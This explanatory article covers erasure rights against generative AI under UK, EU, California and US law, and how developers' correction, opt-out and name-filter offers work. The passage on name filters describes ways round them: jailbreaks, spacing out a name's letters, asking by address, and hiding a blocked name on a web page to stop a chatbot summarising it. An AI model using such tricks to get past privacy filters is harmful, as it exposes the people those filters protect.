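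The ICO said that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with data protection law, and that it was raising the matter with the government. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the regulator accepts that one unresolved problem is how people can get their details removed from a trained model.

In its *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, the campaign group Privacy International argues that the major models can't uphold people's rights under UK law and that regulators shouldn't permit such technology merely for the sake of innovation. The ICO has preferred to negotiate, but it reported in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta had included stopping some data processing until the companies could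 meet their legal obligations.

The ICO is also concerned about extraction. According to Poireault, it warns that training data from the internet may include email signatures and passwords, which criminals could use to break into other systems. The ICO has opened formal investigations into X and xAI over the Grok chatbot's use of personal data and its potential to produce harmful sexualised images. It says it will monitor whether the ten developers keep their promises, and it is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI.

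### California's broader definition and narrower right

California addressed the status of weights more directly. Under a 2024 amendment to its consumer privacy law, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", so a developer there can't avoid the law simply by saying that its model contains only numbers.

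It is somewhat unclear how the wording applies to filters. A chatbot that reliably blocks Susan's diagnosis might not be "capable of outputting" it, even if the diagnosis is still in the weights. But if a jailbreak gets past the filter, the system was capable of outputting it.

The right to delete is also narrower than in Europe. It covers information a business collected from the consumer, so it would apply to what Susan typed into a chatbot but probably not to a medical record the developer found on someone else's website. The law excludes much publicly available information as well.

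A business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. Under the state's regulations, it can comply by erasing the information, by making it impossible to link to the person, or by combining it with other people's so that it no longer describes any one person. The business can delay doing this for information in backups until it next restores or uses them. These options could help a developer that can show its model doesn't reveal Susan's information, but the regulations don't specify what evidence it would need.

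### What developers offer

Developers' privacy policies tend to promise less than the word "delete" might suggest. OpenAI's 2024 policy let people request a correction if ChatGPT said something false about them, but warned that "we may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance". In that case, they could ask OpenAI to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output. Anthropic's 2025 policy offered reasonable efforts to correct false output, but said that this might not be feasible.

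Other offers apply only to future training. When Anthropic began training on consumers' chats in 2025, it let users opt out, but opting out had no effect on models it had already trained. That year Meta gave European users a form for objecting to the use of their public posts. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to block Meta's training, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

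| Offer | Example | Effect on existing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from future training | Anthropic's opt-out, Meta's objection form | None |
| Output filter | OpenAI's removal of personal information from output | None |
| Correction | OpenAI's and Anthropic's correction requests | None, unless the developer trains the model further |
| Removal from weights | Not offered in these policies | The developer would have to retrain |

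Correction is especially difficult because a false statement may not have come from any record. If a chatbot guesses someone's birthday wrong, the developer may find nothing in the training data to correct. *Generative AI and data protection* describes a complaint of this kind that the privacy group noyb filed with Austria's regulator in April 2024, and says that OpenAI neither corrected false information about a person nor answered a request for the data it had processed. According to noyb, the company said it could block the birthday only by blocking everything about the person.

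### How a name filter works

The simplest output filter is a list of names. As the chatbot writes its answer, separate software compares the text with the list and stops the answer if it finds a match. The developer can add a name in minutes without retraining the model. The filter also blocks listed names that the chatbot finds through a web search, which removing a record from the weights would not do.

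In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon fixed the problem. A handful of other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

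A name filter blocks everyone who shares the name. If 1,000 people were called Susan Miller and one of them asked for erasure, the chatbot could no longer discuss the other 999, including any who were authors or politicians. A teacher might be unable to get help with a class list that includes a blocked name. Someone could also hide a blocked name on a web page to stop a chatbot from summarising it.

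Yet the same filter can fail to protect Susan. A user could ask for her name with spaces between the letters, or ask about "the woman who lives at 12 Elm Street", and the answer might reveal her diagnosis without containing her name in its usual form.

A more precise filter could block Susan's name only when it appears with her diagnosis or address. This would spare most people who share her name, but the developer would have to store that information. Storing a digital fingerprint of the information instead would help only a little, because anyone who obtained the stored fingerprints could compute the fingerprints of common names and illnesses and look for matches. A second model could also judge whether an answer reveals private information, but it would sometimes be wrong. If it checked a billion answers a day and wrongly blocked one in 10,000, it would block 100,000 harmless answers daily.

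### When a reply becomes deceptive

The US has no general federal right to erasure, but companies must not deceive consumers about what they have erased. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

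A true statement can still be deceptive if it leaves out something important. Suppose a developer's privacy policy says, "When you ask us to delete your data, we delete it permanently." If the developer deletes only its stored chats and keeps using a model trained on them, many users would reasonably get the wrong impression. The claim is likely to be material, since some people would share less if they knew. The FTC's case against Everalbum included a similar allegation.

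Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text. By the same standard, a developer that had tested its model with only a few questions would have little basis for saying that unlearning had "permanently removed" a person's data.

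This rule also covers claims about hazardous knowledge, which the right to erasure doesn't address. If a company sold a model to schools as having "no knowledge of how to make weapons" when it had only trained the model to refuse, the claim could be deceptive. Reporting the model's test results would be safer. The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek an order, and violating that order can lead to large fines.

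In Europe, a misleading reply could itself breach the GDPR, which requires companies to treat people's data fairly and transparently. An accurate reply to Susan might be: "We found your medical record on two web pages in our training data and deleted both copies. We will not use them to train future models. We trained our current model on them and have not changed its weights. We have added a filter to stop our chatbot from revealing your diagnosis. You can complain to your data protection authority or go to court."

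That reply to Susan would be truthful, but it might not satisfy Article 17. If someone could reasonably extract her diagnosis from the weights, the developer would have admitted in writing that it still held her data.
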